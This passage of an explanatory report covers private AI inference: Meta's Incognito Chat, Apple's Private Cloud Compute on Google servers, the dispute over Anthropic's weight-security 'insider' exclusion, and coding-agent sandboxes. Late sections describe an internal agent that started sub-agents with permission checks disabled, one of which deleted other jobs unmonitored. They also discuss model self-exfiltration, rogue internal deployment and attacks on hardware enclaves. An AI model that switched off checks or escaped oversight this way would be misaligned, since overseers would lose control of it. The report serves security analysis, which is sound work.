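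Police forces are likely to object that Meta can no longer alert them to a threat of violence. Christakis and Swire reply that investigators have more evidence than ever from other sources, such as location records, data about who contacts whom, and cloud backups. This reply is stronger when police already have a suspect than when nobody yet suspects the person, because the conversation with the chatbot may then be the only warning. Christakis and Swire see the question as whether such cases justify keeping everyone else's conversations readable, despite the security risks.

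Meta has not made the same choice in all its products. Five days before announcing Incognito Chat, it withdrew optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages, saying that few people used it. Some outside analysts suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

### Whether one end can be a server

In ordinary messaging, the "ends" are the devices of the people talking. Private Processing puts one end in Meta's data centre, and people disagree about whether it can still fairly be called "end-to-end encrypted".

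*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition of end-to-end encryption, under which nobody except the sender and the intended recipients may learn anything about a message, not even its first letter. The paper recommends processing messages on the user's own device where possible. When they are processed elsewhere, it says no third party should be able to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the system should use it only to fulfil that user's request. It also says a messaging company should not call its service end-to-end encrypted without qualification if third parties use the content of any conversation by default.

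Private Processing meets part of this standard. Its AI features are optional, and Meta intends to use the text only to fulfill the user's request. But someone who defeats a TEE by attacking its chip or software can get the text without breaking the encryption that protected it in transit. Protecting the text therefore depends on AMD, NVIDIA and Meta's code in a way that protecting a message between two phones does not.

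The case for calling an Incognito Chat end-to-end encrypted depends on what counts as an end. Christakis and Swire, who cite work by Chelsea Komlo and Britta Hale on this question, describe the chat as end-to-end encrypted between the user's device and the TEE. They claim only that this is the "closest functional equivalent" to ordinary end-to-end encryption for a service that has to compute on a server. They also offer a more exact name, "operator-blind processing".

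Their argument works better for Incognito Chat than for summaries. A person who writes to Meta AI has chosen it as the recipient, so the program in the TEE can reasonably count as an end. People in a group chat write to one another, so when one member asks for a summary, the program reads messages that other members did not send to it. This is why Knodel and colleagues raise the problem of group consent. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting can keep a chat's messages out of AI features.

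Meta uses the term "end-to-end encryption" inconsistently. In its white paper, it describes Private Processing as a system for cases where "end-to-end encryption is not possible", but later requires data to be "encrypted end-to-end" between the phone and the program in the TEE. The first description is more useful to readers who know the term from messaging, because the second could suggest to them that the hardware and server software no longer matter. The announcement of Incognito Chat does not use the term.

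Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, uses the label without such caution. His chatbot Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, Confer is open source, and people with the technical knowledge can check the code it runs. This check is essential because the model still has to read the prompt on a server, as with Proton's Lumo.

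In March 2026 Marlinspike announced that he would help build Confer's privacy technology into Meta AI while Confer remained independent. *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, by the security engineer Alec Muffett, quotes him comparing the plan to his earlier work, which gave billions of people end-to-end encryption by default. Meta's announcement two months later attributes Incognito Chat to Private Processing and does not mention Confer. A WhatsApp user therefore cannot rely on an inspection of Confer's code and needs researchers to examine the programs that Meta runs.

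## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: keeping the promise on another company's machines

Apple publishes the software of its private inference system, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), for anyone to download, whereas Meta decides which researchers may examine its server programs. PCC handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. When Apple introduced PCC in the June 2024 post *Private Cloud Compute*, it promised that personal data sent there "isn't accessible to anyone other than the user — not even to Apple". PCC ran only on servers that Apple designed and operated until June 2026, when Apple extended it to servers owned by Google.

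### Whom each requirement limits

Apple's engineers set five requirements for PCC. One of them, stateless computation, requires PCC to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even in logs. This mainly limits what people who seek the data later, such as a thief or a court, can obtain. In case a software error leaves data on a server's data disk, the server changes the disk's encryption keys whenever it restarts and never saves the old ones, so nobody can read that data after the restart.

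The ban on privileged runtime access limits what Apple's administrators can do. At an ordinary service, an engineer can log in to a live server during an outage and see what it is processing, and a criminal who steals the engineer's password can do the same. Apple built PCC servers without remote login or general logging, and the servers can send out only the kinds of records that Apple specified and reviewed in advance.

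Apple also wanted "enforceable guarantees", meaning that technology alone, not company policy, should enforce each promise. Apple gives the example of a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming requests. Engineers tracing a fault at an ordinary service might set one to record thousands of users' requests, but PCC's load balancers don't have the keys to read the requests they handle. This requirement limits Apple's managers as well as its engineers, because changing a policy doesn't by itself give anyone access.

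Non-targetability limits attackers who have already compromised some servers, including by physical means. Intel and AMD exclude physical attackers from their threat models, but Apple included them and tried to stop them from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine. As in Meta's system, an outside relay and an anonymous credential hide who is asking. The phone then encrypts the request for only a few servers, which the load balancer picks without knowing whose request it is. Apple designed the selection so that auditors could check it statistically for bias. In *PCC*, a review written the same week, the security company Trail of Bits thought that an attacker who controlled the load balancer could fake those statistics unless the auditors measured traffic on the network itself.

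All these measures depend on software that Apple writes and could change. The remaining requirement, verifiable transparency, is therefore the main limit on Apple as an organisation. Outside researchers must be able to examine the software and confirm that the servers are running that same version.

### A public log that the phone enforces

Apple records measurements of all the code in each release in a public transparency log, from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. Servers run only code that Apple has signed. The phone compares each server's attestation report with the log and encrypts its request so that only servers running software listed there can read it.

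Suppose a government secretly ordered Apple to build a version of Private Cloud Compute that sent out copies of users' prompts. iPhones would refuse to use this version unless Apple listed it in the log. The entry would then be permanent, and researchers could take the program apart and expose the copying.

Exposure might take a while, because Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if related software updates come out first, and phones can accept the release in the meantime. Researchers would see the new log entry immediately but might wait almost three months to learn what the program does. Most of the published software is compiled code. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple released source code for only some components, under a limited-use licence. These include the software on the user's device that checks the servers. Meta has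 not published the equivalent code for WhatsApp.

Apple also gives researchers tools to run the server software on a Mac, with minor modifications, and send it test requests. It offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the company Sentry, received $150,000 for one that let an attacker write files with the system's highest privileges and redirect diagnostic data, as Amir reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026). The payment is good evidence that outsiders can find serious flaws in PCC. It also shows a limit of the log, which can prove that a server runs a listed program but not that the program is free of such flaws.

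Auditors check another part of the system, Apple's controls over how it sets up and protects PCC servers. Apple (2025) named Ernst & Young as the auditor, and it publishes a new report every quarter. According to Apple, the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves. The latest report available in July 2026 covered the year to 30 April, before Apple announced the move to Google.

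### Onto Google's machines

Apple built its newest models with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. The most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and work by agents that use tools, now run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres, while Apple's own servers still handle other requests. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who calls the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". Whether the protection works does not depend on Apple's motive, though he may be right about it.

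The move changed what users rely on each company to do:

| Party | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Approves the server software, makes the phone that checks it, designs the chips and runs the data centres | Approves the server software, makes the phone that checks it and keeps a ledger of the hardware |
| Google | No part in running the service | Owns and runs the machines, and makes the Titan chip that helps verify how they start up |
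| Intel | No part | Makes the main processors and their TDX protection |
| NVIDIA | No part | Makes the GPUs that run the models, and their protection |
| Relay company | Must not help anyone link requests to users | The same |

Apple added several measures because it does not "rely solely on confidential computing". The most important concerns the host's software. Apple had enough bargaining power to get much more access to this software than ordinary cloud customers have. It treats everything from the firmware to the host's operating system as part of PCC's trusted computing base, with the same public logging and ban on privileged access. Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the companies built open-source host software for PCC so that outsiders could inspect it.

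This gives PCC a second line of defence. If someone found a flaw in Intel's TDX like those that broke AMD's SEV-SNP, Google would probably still have to run altered host software to exploit it, and attestation should reveal the alteration.

Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC. As with the software log, new entries can be added, but existing ones can't be secretly changed. Apple intends the ledger to reduce the risk that someone tampers with or replaces a machine before it enters service. Each entry is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. For its own servers, Apple said it took high-resolution images of the components before sealing each machine, then had an outside observer monitor further checks at the data centre. Its 2026 announcement describes no comparable inspection of Google's machines.

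Apple requires at least two "roots of trust" from independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. A root of trust is the hardware whose signature all later checks depend on. A stolen Intel signing key, like those researchers extracted in 2025, should therefore not be enough to fake a PCC server. InfoQ concludes that an attacker who compromises a single vendor cannot break the chain of verification.

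That conclusion is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, but less so if it is Google. Apple's announcement does not specify which two roots are paired for each component, but if one pair were Intel's processor and Google's Titan chip, Google would make one and have physical access to the other. Physical attacks on TDX, such as DDRop, need only cheap parts, and Google's technicians work in the building where the machines are kept. Non-targetability would limit them to reading requests that happened to reach the machines they had opened.

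### Protections phased in over a summer

On 8 June 2026, Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said of users' requests, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone" (Claims Journal, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026). But when Apple's security engineers announced the move to Google, they wrote that the new system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. Federighi may have had the finished system in mind. By the engineers' account, some protections were still missing on Google's machines when he spoke.

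Some of Apple's released software was already sending data to Google. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) describes an iOS 26 permission prompt for the shape-generation tools in Apple's office apps. 9to5Mac inferred that these tools use technology similar to iOS 27's. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reports that the prompt's terms bar Google from training on the data or keeping it long-term.

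Ordinary chatbot companies make promises like those. If PCC's technical limits fully covered these tools, Google could not read the data, and Apple would have little need to forbid Google from training on it. Apple's lawyers may have been cautious, or the tools may run without the full protection.

The preview is over, as Apple had released iOS 27 by 16 September, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026). Apple had also promised an updated security guide, and access for researchers to live servers, by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced that it had finished rolling out the protections or delivered either of these. Researchers have been able to test the original PCC software on their own Macs since 2024, but most of what they know about the Google version comes from the companies that built it.

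In its privacy notice of 14 September, Apple states that data in PCC is "not stored or made accessible to Apple". This sentence covers only Apple, but some requests now run on a machine in another company's building, and the notice does not mention Google. Readers could easily take the sentence to mean that no company can read their data, which is what Apple designed PCC to ensure. Apple also explains in the notice how users can export a record of the requests their devices have sent to PCC.

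### Whether users have only changed whom they trust

PCC is arguably the strongest private inference design a large company has deployed. Each phone checks the server software against a public log before it sends anything, which Google's devices could not yet do in September 2026. Apple publishes the compiled software for everyone, while Meta promises it only to researchers it considers eligible. On rented machines, Apple extends the checks to the host's own system, which ANSSI had found ordinary customers could not do.

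Trail of Bits, working only from Apple's announcement, called the 2024 design "exceptional" and thought it went beyond most other cloud AI services. It also warned that outside review would depend on what Apple, a "notoriously secretive" company, chose to release. Apple has since released more than Trail of Bits seemed to expect.

Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports a speech in which Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, described four levels of cloud AI security. Services at Level 0 rely on policy. Level 1 adds auditable, isolated systems, and Level 2 adds public verification and non-targetability. Level 3 also defends against sophisticated side channels and tampered hardware, and reduces the need to trust whoever runs the data centre. Apple can be expected to do well on a scale it wrote, so this isn't an independent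 ranking, but it is a useful list of questions to ask other providers.

The case against private clouds is that they shift trust without removing it. Users no longer have to trust a provider's privacy policy, but they do have to trust that a chip maker built its hardware correctly and that the companies running the relay and the servers are not working together. Trail of Bits saw this problem in the original PCC, writing that secure hardware would give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple made the chip that attested to the software, the software itself, and the device that checked the result.

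The move to Google partly breaks up that arrangement, since Apple cannot produce Intel's or NVIDIA's signatures. But it adds three companies whose hardware has to work, and academics have repeatedly defeated the kind of protection that Intel and NVIDIA sell. Converge Digest writes that the expansion "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud", which is correct about who approves the software, but Google still has possession of the machines.

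The objection is right about the hardware, but users have still gained something, because each of these companies has less power over their data than an ordinary provider has. OpenAI, for example, could keep millions of deleted chats by changing how its own systems worked. Apple would have to put the offending software in a public log, and Google would have to attack machines without knowing whose requests they would receive. Users now depend on more companies, but it's harder for any one of them to read a chosen person's data unnoticed.

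Sandhu also worries that a government might demand something from Google that it could not get from Apple. If PCC works as Apple describes, an order for past requests would produce nothing, and Google could not add a recording function because Apple approves the software. A government could still order Google to attack the machines physically, which would yield a haphazard sample of many people's requests. That sample would be of little use to an investigator with one suspect, but it could be useful to an intelligence agency that wants to know what people are asking.

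## Model weight security: whether the cloud host counts as an attacker

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that Google could run it without reading users' data. An AI developer that rents computers has a similar worry about its model's weights, because they are stored on the machines that process users' requests. Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI models.

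### Why developers guard weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer. The developer loses money, but Anthropic is more concerned about losing control over how the model is used. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that thieves who ran the model on their own machines would escape Anthropic's monitoring and safeguards. Without Anthropic's filters to interrupt them, they could get long, repeated help with a biological weapon.

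The size of the weights helps the defender because Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. Anthropic also requires any employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires.

These measures are well suited to stopping a lone dishonest employee or a hacker with one stolen password. They do much less against the host, which has the machines and can open one without Anthropic's approval.

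### RAND's five security levels

Developers often measure weight security on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
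| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

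The scale first includes insiders at SL3, alongside industrial spies. A cloud host is harder to place because the scale ranks attackers mainly by people, time and money. Google or Microsoft has the resources for an SL4 operation, but neither would need one to access a server in its own data center.

RAND's top security levels require trusted execution environments (TEEs) that resist physical attack, but the makers of the TEEs in cloud servers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A developer that rents this hardware can't meet the requirement by configuring it more carefully.

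### The exclusion of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for matching a model's protections to its dangers, required some models to meet a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The security part of the standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

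Anthropic listed the attackers it had in mind: hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams", its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and states that target Anthropic specifically.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4. According to the change log, the security part of ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders, or any insider working for a state. The earlier version had explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. In its public history of the policy,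 Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision".

The revision excluded the people best placed to steal the weights from the attackers it covers. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and that a "universal jailbreak" (a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) is more likely to cause that than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself than about theft.

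These are fair reasons for giving insider theft a lower priority, but the exclusion weakens protection against attackers who remain on the list. During a later dispute over the policy, one participant pointed out that criminal gangs typically hack an employee and use that employee's access. A company that doesn't aim to stop a well-placed employee will have trouble stopping a gang that has taken over that employee's account.

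### Corporate spies with their own data centres

The dispute began in November 2025, when Microsoft announced that it would host Claude. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection from corporate espionage teams. He said that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could each assemble such a team. He also reasoned that Claude was available in so many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions that its weights must be in many of their ordinary data centres. If a senior executive approved a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

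He had no inside knowledge of how Anthropic protects its weights on rented machines. He inferred weak protection partly from the paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The paper recommends precautions that, he said, most data centres had not adopted. Published physical attacks on TEEs support his inference, since they suggest that even a host that had adopted many of those precautions might be able to read the weights.

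One defender of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon built so that none of its staff can reach customers' data. NCC Group had reviewed Nitro and found no indication that a cloud company's employee could get such access. That finding is good evidence that a rogue technician couldn't reach the data, but it doesn't show whether Amazon could do so as an organisation, with its executives' approval and control of the hardware, which was what Habryka was asking.

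Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that even this was far too high, because the damage to Microsoft if it were caught would far exceed any gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude raised the chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of being caught was 10%. The expected gain would then be 3% of the company's value, so the theft would pay unless being caught cost more than 30% of that value. Hodak answered that executives do not weigh felonies this way, since they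 could go to prison. Habryka said some do, under enough pressure, and gave Volkswagen as an example.

The hypothetical depends on numbers that Habryka made up, and a real company might doubt that a rival's weights would help it much. But Anthropic promised to protect the weights from corporate spies whether or not any were likely to try, so a low probability of theft doesn't determine whether it kept that promise.

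Habryka mainly wanted to know whether the policy bound Anthropic to anything, and was not asking for stronger security. He thought the policy's security commitments had long been unrealistically ambitious, and he wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He argued that companies may hesitate to spend $100 billion training a model that rivals can steal. Other countries could also examine stolen weights for threats to their own security, though he called this a terrible substitute for an agreement on audits.

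### Two readings of "insider"

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first, writing that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even if its executives supported the attempt. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

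The two answers are consistent only if the hosts' executives count as insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, defended roughly that reading. He said the update put Habryka's scenario out of scope, and he cited a US government definition of "insider threat" that he thought supported him. He thought everyone with authorised access formed a natural category, whichever company employed them. Such people are hard to defend against, and companies already have their own reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

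Karnofsky also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. At AI's current level of capability, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic thieves would contain the danger.

Habryka objected that readers took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. On that reading, he and others he had asked thought the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people, while he estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that people outside Anthropic would be a minority of the group, since he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

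But the footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access to the systems that process the weights. A data centre technician can have that access without permission to access the weights. When Habryka raised this, Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights. Even after asking around, he was not sure why Anthropic had worded the definition that way.

Under this narrower meaning, the promise again included protection against most of the hosts' staff. Karnofsky said his impression was that Anthropic was "highly protected" against them too, including people with physical access to the machines. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought the claim was unlikely to be true, and the exchange ended there.

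### What the policy's text supports

The wording favours Habryka's reading of "insider". Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and in the change log it justified the exclusion by citing "the relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the weights. It also promised to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would be odd if the partner's whole staff were exempt.

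Karnofsky is right that security specialists often use "insider" for contractors and partners as well as employees, but even that broad sense fits Habryka's scenario badly. A technician who steals the weights for money betrays Google as well as Anthropic, whereas a team that steals them on an executive's orders is carrying out Google's decision, so Google's controls on its own staff would not stop it.

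Anthropic had a better defence in the clause that excludes roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could plausibly be three of them. Anthropic had excluded such groups because it expected the model to add little to their ability to do harm, and that reasoning fits companies with advanced models of their own. Habryka had considered this clause and argued that the theft would not need the novel attacks it mentions, and that a list including these companies would soon run well past ten. His first point is weak, because the clause describes what the attackers are capable of, not the method they use. His second is stronger, though "~10" is only approximate. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on this clause in the exchange.

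Habryka showed that Anthropic had promised protection from corporate spies without clearly exempting cloud hosts. He did not show that it had broken the promise, because that depends on protections Anthropic hasn't published. He put the chance that a neutral judge would agree with his reading at about 75%, which seems reasonable. He also reported that Claude agreed with him, but this is weak evidence because chatbots tend to agree with the user.

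The policy left Anthropic to judge such questions itself. Where its wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy, and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification.

### Version 3 and the risk reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still calls its existing protections ASL-3, but now describes them in periodic risk reports. In the first report, published that month, Anthropic again listed corporate espionage among the threats it defends against and excluded sophisticated insiders. It defined these insiders in almost the same words as before, by their access to "systems that process model weights", so the ambiguity Habryka found remained.

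Anthropic first presented the exclusion as a choice and later as a limit on what it could do. In May 2025 it argued that its models were not dangerous enough to warrant protection against these insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them, and against the most capable states, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later explanation is more useful to outsiders because they can learn from it that the protection is missing, whether or not they think it necessary.

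The next report, in August, kept the same exclusions, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic added that no leading developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It also expects stopping them to get harder as it uses computers from more providers, whose security varies. Anthropic lists ten security controls in the report but withholds caveats on six of them and does not say which six.

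In its discussion of new providers, Anthropic worries that others might break into the hosts. Its 2025 description of ASL-3 also included attacks on cloud companies among the ways a thief might reach the weights, and it required partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. The physical attacks it described involved Anthropic's offices and employees. Anthropic considered that a host might be attacked or might employ a thief, but it did not treat the host company itself as a possible attacker.

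*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, recommends higher security, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or fully automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" it on its own. For its own models, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving ASL-3 and, for those that could fully automate AI research, to completing ambitious security research projects.

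Anthropic writes in these recommendations that companies credibly bound by an industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. The sentence doesn't mention the hosts, but it bears on them, because under such a regime Anthropic could host Claude with Google or Microsoft without having to defend the weights against them. That may be sensible if an outside body enforces the rules, but the weights would then be protected from the host by an agreement, and the host would still be able to take them.

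The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale: SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Its top recommendation matches Anthropic's, and like Anthropic, Google offers these levels as advice to the whole industry. Its lowest recommendation is weaker than Anthropic's, because SL2 covers neither the organised criminals nor the corporate spies on Anthropic's ASL-3 list. Google mostly runs its models in its own data centres, so it has less reason to fear a rival host, and the larger question is what Google itself may do with the model.

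### Access without theft

Stealing the weights gives an attacker an unfiltered model, but people can also get one without theft. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic let about 50,000 contractors use its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The contractors worked for outside companies that rated the models' answers, and Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the saved conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

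When Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, it described the main danger as many people gaining access to an unguarded model. Starting that same month, it gave tens of thousands of people such access, which could have happened without any failure in the controls on its weights.

In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key for Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could reach it for roughly two weeks. They took no weights. Anthropic closed the route within a day of learning about it.

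The developer's own use is harder to limit, because the developer can run its strongest model without filters for any purpose it approves, without stealing a key. Anthropic recognises this danger in version 3.4 of the policy. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers prevent even the most privileged insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around an internal policy on how staff may use the models. That would be a stronger limit than any in ASL-3, but it is only a recommendation to the industry.

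For such models, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This could expose an executive who secretly misuses a model. It would help less against a use that the company's leaders had openly approved, unless someone outside their control could read the records and act on them.

### Models that stay inside the company

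Developers can reduce the risks of public misuse by not releasing a model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it had built for internal use. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic told reporters that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

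A model withheld from the public can still be unsafe inside the company. In the same report, whose assessment includes Model 2, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

Strong weight security does little to reduce the risk that a company's internal model makes a mistake or pursues an aim its developer did not intend. The model may write the company's code, run its experiments and help to train its successor, with permissions that no customer would get. Either failure can happen even if every measure against theft works.

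ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, though the incident involved no theft. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents, so the company found out only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

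Weight security does restrain a model in one respect, because limits on outgoing data slow "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to computers outside the company, as they would slow a human thief. Anthropic assesses this danger, and in August its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside the theft of weights. Since April the company had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It had also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. That leaves fewer of the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes from its scope, but doesn't guarantee that those who remain would be stopped.

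Anthropic also lists the danger of a "rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running inside the company without proper oversight. Limits on outgoing data don't stop this, because the weights never leave. Anthropic argues that it would detect either event. The blogger thezvi was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. He pointed to a test in which models had unintended internet access for a long time before anyone noticed.

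### Weights that their owner cannot read

A developer can currently read its own weights, even if an employee needs a colleague's approval. One proposal would remove this ability by extending the confidential computing that RAND recommends. A secure chip would create an encryption key that never leaves the chip, and the weights would be encrypted everywhere outside it. The chip would decrypt them only for a program that independent reviewers had approved, and that program could send out the model's answers but not the weights.

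If this worked, a bribed engineer, a dishonest chief executive or a cloud host would have nothing readable to hand over. Anthropic would then no longer have to decide whether Google's staff count as insiders.

Protecting model weights from their own developer would need better hardware than cloud companies now offer. A developer with its own data centre can open the machines as easily as a cloud host can, so today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) would not reliably keep it out. Who approves programs matters just as much, because a developer that can approve a program alone can approve one that releases the weights. Other parties would have to share that power and understand each new version of a program well enough to judge whether to refuse it.

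Keeping the weights secret from their owner also makes ordinary work harder. Engineers change the weights throughout training, and safety researchers read them to study how a model reaches its answers. Approved programs could do some of this, and in 2024 Anthropic was already planning research tools that work "without direct access to model weights". But a researcher with a new idea would have to wait for reviewers to approve the code. The developer could also lose the model if the chips holding the key failed. It could keep a spare key elsewhere, but whoever held the spare could decrypt the weights.

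Even if the weights stayed perfectly secret, someone could still imitate the model through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. Anthropic treats about 10,000 conversations as enough for a serious attempt by an outsider, and the owner could generate far more conversations through the approved program. The owner could also keep using the original model for any task the program allowed. A model with access to tools could still delete files or break into other computers while its weights stayed encrypted.

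## Agent sandboxes: protecting the machine, the user's data and the world

The usual precaution against damage by an AI agent is to run it in a sandbox. This does a good deal to protect the user's computer from the agent and gives partial protection against outsiders who try to trick the agent into doing harm, but it does little to limit what the provider receives. A buyer who hears that an agent "runs in a sandbox" may assume that it covers all three.

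### What two coding agents restrict

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and tests software by running commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic describes the agent's built-in sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces around those commands. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. It can still read the rest of the user's home folder unless the user blocks this separately. Users can also list files and settings that hold passwords or keys, and the sandbox hides these from commands. Claude Code normally asks before a command connects to a website that the user has not yet permitted.

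This sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it covers only commands and the programs they start. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Some helper programs that link Claude to other services run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default, though an administrator can change this. Anthropic warns that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary". Users who want a single boundary can run the whole agent in a container, a sealed-off environment on the same computer, or in a virtual machine, which isolates it more strongly.

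OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it starts with network access turned off and usually can't touch anything outside the current project. A separate approval policy determines when it must ask the user before acting. Users can remove the file and network limits by choosing a mode called "danger-full-access". In *Sandbox security*, OpenAI warns developers that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment offers. The protection therefore depends on what whoever sets up the environment leaves out of it.

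OpenAI follows similar advice. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for its own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Neither company presents its sandbox as protection from the company. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns users that isolation "does not change what is sent to the model".

### One folder and three permitted sites

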